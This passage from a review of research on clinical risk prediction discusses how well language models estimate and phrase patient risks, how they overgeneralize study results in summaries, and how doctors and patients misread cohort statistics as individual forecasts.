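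The estimates were still somewhat useful for deciding when to abstain. Those near 0% or 100% were right more often, especially on tasks the model did well overall, so a system could withhold the rest. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 50% is right only half the time. Abstaining this way would also exclude many of the patients whose outlook is least clear.

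Performance on one question was a poor guide to performance on another. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in AUROC was between tasks that used the same dataset, so here too each new question needs its own validation. The models' estimates of their own performance were also unreliable.

The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble estimating the size of a risk. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the clinical data and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain and asked it to estimate each patient's chance of dying in the hospital or leaving with at least moderate disability. GPT-5 ranked the patients as well as a model trained at the same hospital, with an AUROC of 0.85 for both, but its estimates were generally too low.

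The researchers also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. GPT-5's score was 17% worse than the score it would have received for giving every patient the overall rate of 79%, although the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. Repeating the question five times produced nearly the same estimates, so a doctor who asked again to check the answer would have been falsely reassured.

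Other models predict death too often. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* tested a GPT model on the notes of critically ill patients. The model correctly identified about 94% of those who died in hospital but only about 22% of those who survived, so it predicted death for most of the survivors.

Correcting the scale of the estimates can be easy for anyone with local data. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.926, but its expected calibration error was about 29 percentage points. A correction with two parameters, fitted to between 50 and 200 patients whose outcomes were known, reduced the error to less than 1 point without changing the ranking. The AUROC may overstate how well the model ranks patients, because the researchers had adapted the model on notes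 from the same hospital database. A doctor who types one question into a general chatbot has no such correction.

A language model may also fail to rank patients well by risk. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long patients with five kinds of cancer would live. They compared its predictions with those of random forests adapted for survival times and trained separately for each cancer in each of two patient groups. For prostate cancer in one group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for the forest. But it ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both groups. This can happen because predictions close to the average for every patient can have a modest error without showing which patients are in more danger. An average error of 5.5 years is also too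 large to be of much help to a patient who asks how long they have to live.

Calibration was mostly poor, although the paper is inconsistent about the extent. According to the results section, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the calibration test for every cancer in both groups, but the discussion section lists two cancers in one group as exceptions.

Performance also depends on the form of the patient's record. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared general language models with specialised ones. The AUROC scores given here measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, but not how well calibrated its probabilities are. Using notes from the first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.880 for a clinical language model fine-tuned for the task. With structured data such as laboratory values, GPT-5 reached 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a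 specialised model trained on the full dataset.

### When the routes mix

A chatbot can combine the result from a prediction model or a cohort with an estimate from its own weights, so it may use a tested model and still report a different number. In a second experiment, Matsumoto and colleagues gave GPT-5 the trained model's probability for each patient and asked for its own estimate. GPT-5's Brier score was now 19% better than giving everyone the overall rate, compared with 23% better for the trained model alone.

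Something similar can happen when a system shows a language model the records of similar patients. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether patients with 11 kinds of cancer would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. In some versions, the prompt also included the notes and outcomes of five other patients. These are the average results across the 11 cancers:

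| Prompt | Predicted to die | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's note, original wording | 69% | 46.9% | 0.828 |
| Patient's note, different wording | 36% | 75.1% | 0.858 |
| With five random patients | 18% | 82.7% | 0.809 |
| With five similar patients | 18% | 82.8% | 0.818 |

Rewording the question alone halved the number of deaths the model predicted. Adding other patients to the prompt as examples raised accuracy because the model then predicted death less often, but it worsened the ranking of patients, and similar patients were hardly more useful as examples than random ones. The model predicted death more often when more of the five examples had died. About 16% of the patients died, so a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time, more often than the model was with any of these prompts.

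A better method of finding similar patients recovered about half of the loss in ranking, and a larger model from the same family showed the same overall pattern. The study didn't test a frontier model. A doctor who saw an answer described as "based on five similar patients" might reasonably mistake it for a statistic from a small cohort, but it is the language model's own estimate, given five examples.

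Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, use similar patients during training instead. They work with older clinical language models that return a risk score and don't hold a conversation. For each training patient, the software finds the $K$ patients whose notes are most alike and calculates the share who had the outcome:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_K(i)} y_j.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_K(i)$ is the set of patients most like patient $i$, and $y_j$ is 1 if patient $j$ had the outcome. Training pulls the patient's estimate towards both this share and her actual outcome, and another part of the training penalizes confident mistakes. The individual estimate therefore depends partly on a very local cohort statistic.

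This improved calibration measures on all five outcomes that Wang and colleagues tested. One model's Brier score for predicting death within seven days of leaving hospital fell from 0.032 to 0.015 (lower is better), and its AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.892. But only 0.88% of patients died in that time, so giving every patient an estimate of 0.88% would have scored about 0.009. The model's Brier score was still worse than that, probably because the training gave extra weight to the rare deaths.

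CURA also reduced false reassurance on four of the five outcomes. Wang and colleagues use this term for patients who had the outcome although the model had confidently rated them as low-risk, which by their definition means an estimated risk below about 1.3%. A model could therefore improve on this measure just by giving everyone a higher estimate, so the result needs to be read alongside calibration.

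### Putting a risk into words

A chatbot may leave out the number and call a death "unlikely", which could describe a risk of either 18% or 9%. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine language models choose such phrases. They simulated predictions for every combination of ten likelihoods, from 5% to 95%, and ten levels of uncertainty. For each combination, a language model saw 100 risk values scattered around a central value. It then chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

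The researchers presented the numbers in six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. They repeated each test ten times at each of ten randomness settings. The models were generally consistent. Six of the nine scored above 0.8 out of 1 for choosing the same likelihood phrase each time, and GPT-5.4 scored 1 for both kinds of phrase.

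This study uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases it never uses. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model 0.78, while most of the others scored considerably lower. For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how widely the values were scattered.

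One possible explanation was that the models couldn't work out the likelihood and uncertainty from 100 raw values. But supplying both as summary statistics didn't improve any model's calibration. This suggests that the difficulty lies in matching a phrase to a number, even when the model is given the number.

The low uncertainty scores partly reflect the study's design. At a likelihood of 45%, the most scattered values mostly fell within about 14 percentage points of the centre, and the least scattered within about 3. Few people would call even the wider spread "completely uncertain", but the scoring penalized models that never used the phrase. Scoring the same answers against the variance of the predictions raised GPT-5.4's result to 0.57. Six of the nine models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their poor results are weak evidence about leading chatbots. GPT-5.4, the only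 frontier model, handled likelihood well but still had trouble with uncertainty.

### From past patients to patients in general

Language models also change the scope of results when they summarize research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped a limit on who the result applied to, moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

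In one study, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. A Llama model's summary of the study suggested that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary omitted the 90-day period and presented what had happened to those patients as a general fact about the drugs.

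Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. The summaries had more, and for several models the share rose further when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

For full medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions, which aren't necessarily false. But someone who asks for a summary of a study expects it to preserve the limits of the study's conclusions.

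Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and there is less evidence on the newer ones. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and two chatbots to choose the best wording for a research finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Most people preferred "This study suggests", and so did DeepSeek, so the ChatGPT-5 result doesn't hold for all models. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main problem for all three. Retrieving related medical literature for the models improved the scores only slightly.

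These studies examine how a model extends a result from the patients in a study to patients in general. No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models restate a group's result as a forecast for one person. A researcher could test this by giving a model the count of 36 deaths among 200 women, asking whether a particular woman will live three months, and recording how often the reply keeps the count and how often it says her risk is 18%. The work on summaries makes the second reply plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

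## How clinicians and patients read the numbers

Even if a chatbot accurately reports that 36 of 200 women died within 90 days, the doctor may take this to mean that the current patient has an 18% risk. No published experiment seems to have tested for this mistake directly, by showing clinicians the same figure both as a count of past patients and as an estimate for one patient. Researchers have studied several related errors, including one that closely resembles this one.

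### Taking a precise average for a predictable outcome

A large study can estimate an average very precisely while individual outcomes remain hard to predict. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts distinguish the two, using three preregistered, randomized experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same scientific results in charts that showed sampling uncertainty, outcome variability or both. Charts that showed only sampling uncertainty, which is what scientists usually show, led even these experts to significantly overestimate how well treatments worked. Charts that showed both gave people a more accurate picture and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the results.

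An earlier paper, *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), reports two experiments with lay people that help explain the error. Participants recruited online imagined a boulder-sliding contest against an equally skilled opponent. They could pay to rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

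Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals around the two averages, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover about 95% of individual slides. The bars extend very different distances on either side of the average:

$$\underbrace{1.96 \times \frac{15.3}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ m}}_{\text{confidence interval}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{1.96 \times 15.3 \approx 30 \text{ m}}_{\text{prediction interval}}$$

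The short bars don't overlap, which makes the special boulder look like a sure winner. The long bars overlap almost completely.

People who saw the confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder, compared with 67% for people who saw the prediction intervals. They were also willing to pay more for it, an average of 80 "Ice Dollars" instead of 50. With a prize of 250, the boulder was worth 17.50 to someone who cared only about expected winnings. When the caption explained both kinds of interval, the difference in what people would pay shrank from 30 to 18.

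The charts also had different axes, from about 99 to 105 metres for the confidence intervals and 70 to 130 for the prediction intervals. In the second experiment, Hofman and colleagues redrew the confidence intervals on the wider axis. This lowered the average offer from 88 to 70, still well above the 52 that people offered after seeing prediction intervals. It lowered people's estimates of the chance of winning only slightly.

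Participants in that experiment also placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to end. Every group got the averages about right, but people who had seen confidence intervals placed the balls too close together, underestimating how much individual slides differ from the average. When the special boulder's true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, their average estimate of it rose by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for people who had seen prediction intervals.

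A treatment trial can create the same impression. Suppose that 15% of 20,000 women given a new drug for pulmonary embolism die within 90 days, compared with 18% of 20,000 given the usual care. The 95% intervals are 14.5% to 15.5% and 17.5% to 18.5%, so a chart of them looks decisive. But if each woman who took the drug were paired at random with one who had the usual care, the woman who took the drug would be the only survivor in about 15% of pairs and the only one to die in about 12%. In the other 72% or so, both women would have the same outcome.

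These experiments come closest to testing whether people confuse cohort statistics with individual estimates, because participants used facts about averages to judge what would happen in a single case. But they concerned the benefit of a treatment, not one patient's risk, and every boulder slide came from the group the chart described. The corresponding mistake for the invented patient would be to put more trust in the 18% as a forecast for her because the search had found 20,000 women instead of 200. The experiments make that mistake plausible but don't show how many doctors would make it.

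A wide interval can mislead readers in the opposite direction. Suppose a small trial's 95% interval runs from 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 4 more. The interval includes zero, but the best estimate is 3 fewer deaths. In *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Agarwal and colleagues surveyed internal medicine physicians about results with such wide intervals. Fewer than 20% identified an effect other than zero. A doctor who reads intervals this way might also dismiss a cohort statistic from eight patients as uninformative, though the researchers didn't ask about that.

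Charts can also affect what people believe about the members of a group. In experiments with charts of social outcomes, *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) found that readers were more likely to attribute a difference between groups to the people themselves when a chart showed only each group's average than when it also showed how much individuals varied. These readers used a group's average to form a belief about its members, although the belief was about causes, not anyone's probability of an outcome.

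Clinicians often expect too much from treatments. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 542 clinicians about common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure and osteoporosis (*Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, 2021). Most of them significantly overestimated the chance that a patient would benefit, and those who expected more benefit were more likely to treat similar patients in their own practice. Some may have mistaken a precise average for a large individual benefit, while others may have forgotten the trial results or never seen them.

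Clinicians do better when a display directly shows the uncertainty about one patient. In *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*, Dutch and Norwegian clinicians saw a patient's test score, the cutoff for a diagnosis and the score's margin of error. They then judged how likely it was that the patient really met the cutoff. Most overestimated the probability, but the average answer was close to the truth and the vast majority of decisions were correct. Answers varied widely between clinicians, and from one question to the next for the same clinician. The task was about a score the patient already had, which is easier to reason about than a future outcome, such as whether the patient will be alive in three months.

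### A percentage of what?

A statement such as "You have an 18% chance" gives a probability for a single event. It doesn't name the group the percentage refers to, so the listener has to supply one.

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Respondents could answer that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. In all four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

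Familiarity with percentage rain forecasts helped only a little. Most people misunderstood the percentage in both Amsterdam, which had had such forecasts since 1975, and Athens, where the mass media carried none. People who had spent more of their lives with the forecasts were slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). Some respondents thought the percentage referred to some other group, such as 3 out of 10 meteorologists. Official explanations could add to the confusion, as the Dutch weather service's website did by describing the percentage partly as a measure of the forecaster's certainty and partly as the share of the country that would get wet.

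The misunderstanding had little effect on what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked respondents how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for people who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

A percentage can cause needless worry when patients don't know what it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many became anxious. He later said instead that three to five of every 10 people he prescribed it to had such a problem, which seemed to put patients more at ease. When he asked how they had understood the first version, many said they had expected something to go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

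The story is an anecdote, but Gigerenzer and Galesic, in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, tested the psychiatrist's original statement on 190 adults in Berlin. They divided the respondents by age and by numeracy, or skill with numbers:

| Interpretation | Aged 18–35, high numeracy | Aged 18–35, low numeracy | Aged 60–77, high numeracy | Aged 60–77, low numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
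| 30–50% of patients who take the drug will have a problem | 78% | 65% | 38% | 33% |
| Patients will have a problem in 30–50% of their encounters | 8% | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Patients will find sex 30–50% less enjoyable | 6% | 12% | 10% | 21% |
| Something else | 8% | 14% | 19% | 13% |

Gigerenzer and Galesic conclude that numeracy made almost no difference and that the wording is at fault. The 13-point difference between the two younger groups could easily be due to chance, so it is consistent with their conclusion. Age made a much larger difference. About 73% of the younger adults chose the intended meaning, compared with about 34% of the older ones, who were closer in age to the fictional patient.

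Her 18% chance of dying within 90 days is harder to misread in these ways, because she can die only once. A listener will probably understand that the percentage refers to people, but may not know whether those people are all patients with a pulmonary embolism, women of about her age with one, or women who also have normal blood pressure and no history of cancer. Saying "18 out of 100 patients" would not settle this. The experiments show that people lose track of what a percentage counts, but they do not show that people confuse a broad group of patients with a narrow one.

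Gigerenzer and Galesic recommend stating risks as frequencies because a frequency always refers to a group, but they acknowledge that some patients misinterpret a risk even when they know which group it describes. The psychiatrist's new wording may also have reassured patients partly because each could assume they would not be among the three to five people with problems.

Clinicians can calculate a patient's risk from the wrong group even when they have all the numbers. In an invented example, 1,000 people come to hospital with a suspected pulmonary embolism and 100 of them have one. A blood test is positive in 95 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. The test detects 95% of clots, but only 95 of the 365 people with a positive result, or 26%, have a clot. A clinician who tells a patient with a positive result that she has a 95% chance of a clot has divided by the 100 people with clots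 instead of the 365 with positive results.

*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports an online survey that posed a problem of this kind, for which the right answer was also 26%. Of 681 respondents, only 15% answered within 5 percentage points of that. The share was 9% when the problem gave percentages within each group and 21% when it gave counts of people, as in the example above. This is a reference class error, made by people who could have found the correct group in the question. Both the correct group and the wrong one are cohorts, so the survey did not test whether people can distinguish a count from a forecast.

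### "20 out of 100" and "20%"

The format of a number can change a decision about one person even when the group it describes stays the same. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders and asked them to judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The researchers also tested how clinicians responded to someone else's risk estimate.

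The marketing software company Turtl describes a comparison in which one group of clinicians read that "patients similar to Mr. Jones" had an estimated 20% chance of committing an act of violence. The other group read the same estimate as "20 out of 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones". Of the clinicians who read the percentage, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those who read the count.

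Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the images the two formats bring to mind. "20 out of 100" may make a reader picture 20 people committing violent acts, while "20%" is more abstract.

The format also affected the clinicians' own estimates. They gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more options at the low end, even after instruction in how to make such judgments. They also gave lower estimates when asked for a frequency instead of a probability. But at any given likelihood, they considered a patient more dangerous if they had expressed that likelihood as a frequency. A doctor's own estimate of a patient's risk depends partly on the response format, so it isn't a fixed standard for judging a tool's number.

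The effect may not extend to most doctors. Slovic and colleagues sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and only 28% replied. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work, again found that frequencies led to more cautious decisions, as did vivid descriptions of violence, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. They may have particular reason to picture the worst outcome. Neither survey shows how a hospital doctor would respond to a risk of death from a blood clot.

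Stating the risk as a frequency calmed the psychiatrist's patients but alarmed the clinicians. This may be because his new wording also corrected a misunderstanding, so his patients no longer worried about every sexual encounter. The clinicians read about patients similar to Mr. Jones in both versions, so only the format changed for them.

For the same reason, their reactions don't show whether people confuse cohort statistics with individual estimates, but they do show why the confusion is hard to study. A database search naturally produces a count, such as "36 of 200 women", and a prediction model produces a percentage, such as "18%". If doctors responded differently to the two, the cause might be the format rather than any understanding of where the numbers came from. A fair experiment would have to present both as counts or both as percentages.

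### One patient or a thousand

Doctors may also treat the same risk differently when they think about one patient instead of many. In a study published in 1990, Redelmeier and Tversky gave physicians and students medical scenarios about either an individual or a group of comparable patients, and the two versions often led to different decisions. In one scenario, the treatment for a blood condition was risky but beneficial on average. Students were more likely to recommend it for one woman than for many women with the same condition.

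If this were a general tendency, replacing an individual estimate with a cohort statistic could change a decision even when both numbers were 18%. But the result has not held up well. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave a similar scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied whether the question concerned an individual or a group, whether it used probabilities or frequencies, and how it worded the answers. None of these had a statistically significant effect on the strength of the recommendations. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, jurors given the revised wording recommended treatment *more* often for the group, the opposite of the original finding.

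The original comparison had also mixed two differences, because the individual version used probabilities and the group version used frequencies. A later experiment separated them. It involved 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates, who ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without a vaccine, 600 of every 1,000 people would catch the flu. Each vaccine reduced that number but caused some reactions twice as bad as the flu. Half of the versions asked about one patient and half about 1,000. The average rank of "no vaccine" was:

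| Decision for | Risks as percentages | Risks as numbers of patients |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 8.40 | 8.39 |
| 1,000 patients | 7.54 | 8.79 |

Responses did not differ significantly between decisions about one patient and decisions about 1,000, and doctors responded much like undergraduates. The format mattered only for the 1,000 patients, where vaccination looked better when the figures were given as numbers of people rather than percentages. The experiment had a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original blood-condition scenario. In that scenario, the effect accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in responses, compared with less than half a percent in this experiment and in the exact replication among the jurors.

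People still expect to decide differently from the two perspectives. Asked how "no vaccine" would look from the other perspective, 73% of the undergraduates who answered said it would seem better or worse. This expectation fits research on gambling, where many people refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but accept a series of 100 such bets because the wins will probably outweigh the losses.

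Medicine is different, perhaps because people will add up their own wins and losses but won't set one patient's gain against another's harm. In line with this, Redelmeier and Tversky found in 1992 that physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for knee pain if the same patient would receive it repeatedly.

The original claim now has little support as a general rule. In 1994, Hux, Levinton and Naylor also found no difference between physicians' willingness to prescribe a drug to one patient and to recommend it in a guideline. All these decisions were hypothetical, so a difference might still appear with real patients. But if the invented patient's risk really is 18%, it probably matters little whether her doctor thinks of her as an individual or as one of a hundred women. The larger danger is that the doctor uses 18% when 9% is a better estimate for her.

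None of these experiments tested that danger, because they gave the individual and the group the same risks. In the flu experiment, participants read that researchers had tested the vaccines on people "very similar to your patients". This wording removed the uncertainty a doctor faces when deciding whether a cohort statistic applies to a patient.

*Outcome orientation* describes a different problem that thinking about one patient at a time may cause. People with this habit predict each outcome separately and neglect the group of comparable events it belongs to. A doctor who thought this way might take "an 18% risk of death" to mean "she will live", and wrongly blame the tool if she died. The article relates a known error in probability to medicine and argues that it does harm, but this argument doesn't establish how common the error is among doctors who use risk estimates.

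### When an AI system supplies the group

Doctors may also accept an AI system's grouping of patients even when the evidence contradicts it. In two experiments, physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had supposedly classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug, and they learned the outcome after treating each one. The classification was wrong, because all the patients were equally sensitive. The drug worked moderately well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

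In both experiments, the physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the outcomes. In the second, they also failed to realize that the drug was useless. A group label had shaped their beliefs about individual patients, which is similar to the problem with the invented patient. However, the label was false, whereas an 18% death rate can be correct for its cohort. The physicians also saw a category rather than a percentage, so the experiments test trust in a classification more than understanding of a risk.

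Showing a group figure beside an individual one may not stop people from confusing the two. A systematic review of research on communicating health numbers found evidence that adding the population's average risk to a message about a person's own risk may not affect how well people remember it. Recall is a limited test, though, because someone can remember both numbers and still misunderstand how they differ.

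A doctor who uses the wrong group's risk is unlikely to discover the mistake through experience. The physicians in the experiments had trouble even though they saw the result of each treatment, and the invented patient's doctor would have to wait 90 days to learn one outcome. The doctor would need to follow roughly 100 similar patients to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a supposed 9% risk was really 18%. Few doctors see that many women of her age with the same diagnosis, normal blood pressure and no history of cancer, and even fewer count how many die.

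## What the confusion does to trust

Doctors will rarely learn from experience that a number is wrong, so they have to decide on other grounds how far to trust it. Appropriate reliance means relying on a tool's output as far as the evidence for it warrants, and no further. The 18% and the 9% need different kinds of evidence, so a doctor who mistakes one for the other will look for the wrong kind.

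A colleague can check the 18% against the hospital's own records. If the cohort was defined properly and counted correctly, the doctor can fully rely on the figure as a statement about those 200 women. To rely on it as a forecast for this patient, the doctor also needs a reason to think her prospects are like theirs. Her chart gives two reasons to doubt that, since she has normal blood pressure and has never had cancer.

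How much to trust the 9% depends on how well calibrated the model is in hospitals like this one and how stable its estimate is for this patient. Riley and colleagues point out that researchers can also check calibration separately by age, sex or ethnic group. Such a check would show whether the estimates match observed outcomes among older women, although the results are less certain for smaller groups.

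Doctors can easily confuse evidence for one number with evidence for the other. Suppose an auditor checks all 200 charts and confirms the 36 deaths, and the hospital labels the 18% "verified". A doctor who reads the 18% as a personal forecast will think someone has verified the forecast. Another doctor might take the 9% for a count, ask to see the patients behind it, and stop trusting the tool when it can't list any, even if a large validation study supports the model.

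Most software does little to prevent this. Gray, Page and colleagues, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use or open to the public. The most common way of expressing uncertainty was a bare probability such as "risk of X = 70%", which 68 of the tools used. Other tools sorted patients into risk levels, and one called any probability below 50% low risk, which would cover both the 18% and the 9%. Gray and colleagues also warn that a high overall accuracy figure can reassure users when a particular patient's diagnosis is still very uncertain.

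### What one outcome can tell a doctor

Suppose the doctor treats the 18% and the 9% as rival forecasts and waits to see what happens to the patient. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the actual outcome:

$$\text{if she dies: } \frac{0.18}{0.09} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{if she lives: } \frac{0.91}{0.82} \approx 1.11$$

If the doctor initially thought the two forecasts equally credible, the patient's death would raise confidence in the 18% forecast from 50% to 67%, because death is twice as likely under that forecast as under the 9% one. Her survival is much more likely, but it would raise confidence in the 9% forecast only from 50% to 53%, because survival is only about 1.1 times as likely under that forecast as under the 18% one.

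A few patients are hardly better than one. If two of ten similar women died, the likelihood ratio would be $2^2 \times (0.82/0.91)^8$, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of 18% over 9%, which is weaker evidence than a single death. It would take about 120 patients to have an 80% chance of discovering that a supposed 18% risk was really 9%, and slightly fewer to detect the opposite mistake.

A single outcome is stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. If a tool had put the woman's risk at 0.1% and she died, her death would favour an estimate of 9% over 0.1% by 90 to 1, and the doctor would be right to suspect an error. Even then, a hospital whose software has issued thousands of 0.1% estimates should expect a few such deaths. The death is also much weaker evidence if someone chose the case because the patient died.

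One case can also expose a faulty input. Suppose the doctor rechecks the chart after the woman's death and finds a history of cancer that the software missed. The 9% would have been a mistake even if she had lived. After a single bad outcome, looking for such mistakes is more useful than asking whether the percentage was right.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, and so seeing its errors, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The participants weren't clinicians. Physicians can make the opposite mistake, as they did when they kept trusting an AI system's false labels of patients' sensitivity to a drug.

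Neither result shows how a doctor would respond when a patient with an estimated risk of 9% dies. Her death wouldn't in itself make the estimate wrong, but a doctor who asked "Will she live three months?" and read the reply as an answer about her may well judge the reply by whether she lives. The doctor is less likely to do this if the reply is that 36 of 200 women died, because that is plainly about other people.

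### Trusting a count as a forecast

Over-reliance occurs when the doctor takes the 18% as this woman's own risk and assumes that the tool accounts for everything in her chart. The doctor then sees no reason to think about her blood pressure or her lack of a cancer history. The resulting risk estimate is probably too high for her, but it would be too low for other patients, which could do more harm.

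Suppose the hospital closely monitors anyone with a risk of 25% or more. If doctors gave each of the 200 invented women the same 18% risk, they would closely monitor none of them. Yet 80 of the women had low blood pressure, a history of cancer or both, and the death rate in each of those groups was above 25%. Those 80 women accounted for 25 of the 36 deaths.

Patients and their families can't easily find out what a percentage describes, and they may wonder about it for years. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient and public group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. The speaker, apparently a patient's relative, recalls a consultant saying that the patient had a "70% chance of survival", and now wonders how reliable that figure was. The speaker says that knowing how uncertain it was might have led to different treatment, and would have given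 the family a chance to weigh the treatment's effectiveness against its side effects.

The uncertainty interval the speaker wanted would have answered only part of the question. If the 70% came from 140 survivors among 200 past patients, its 95% interval would be about 63% to 76%. That range wouldn't show whether those 200 patients resembled this one. Survival is much lower when Ewing sarcoma has spread by the time of diagnosis, so a figure for all patients would be too low for some patients and too high for others. The family would have learned more by asking which patients the 70% was based on.

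The speaker also doubts how reliable the 70% figure is "at the individual level". No interval could fully resolve that doubt, but a doctor could still have told the family which facts about the patient the figure was based on. The speaker calls making patients aware of a model's uncertainty "ethically mandatory", but accepts that some people won't want the information, particularly if only one treatment is available.

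Some over-reliance has nothing to do with numbers. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged medical advice without knowing who or what had written it. They rated the AI-generated advice as more trustworthy than the doctors', even when it was wrong. Since they didn't know the source, their ratings must reflect the text itself rather than a general faith in AI. Readers could likewise trust "Her risk is about 18%" more than they should because it is well written.

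### "My patient is different"

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which someone dismisses a sound number because it is based on data from other people. In experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), reported in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, participants were less likely to use care from an automated provider than from a human one, and they would pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI system is less able than a person to take account of someone's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI* quotes Longoni and Morewedge as saying that people see medical care from AI as "suited to treat an average patient".

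This resistance has limits. In an experiment on skin cancer screening, participants rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. The average was 4.6 when the second provider was a computer slightly more accurate than the human, and 6.0 when the computer was much more accurate. Participants leaned towards the better computer, but less strongly than they leaned towards a human with the same advantage in accuracy. In a later reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and her colleagues say that people don't always reject AI, but weigh their reluctance against other things, such as cost and performance.

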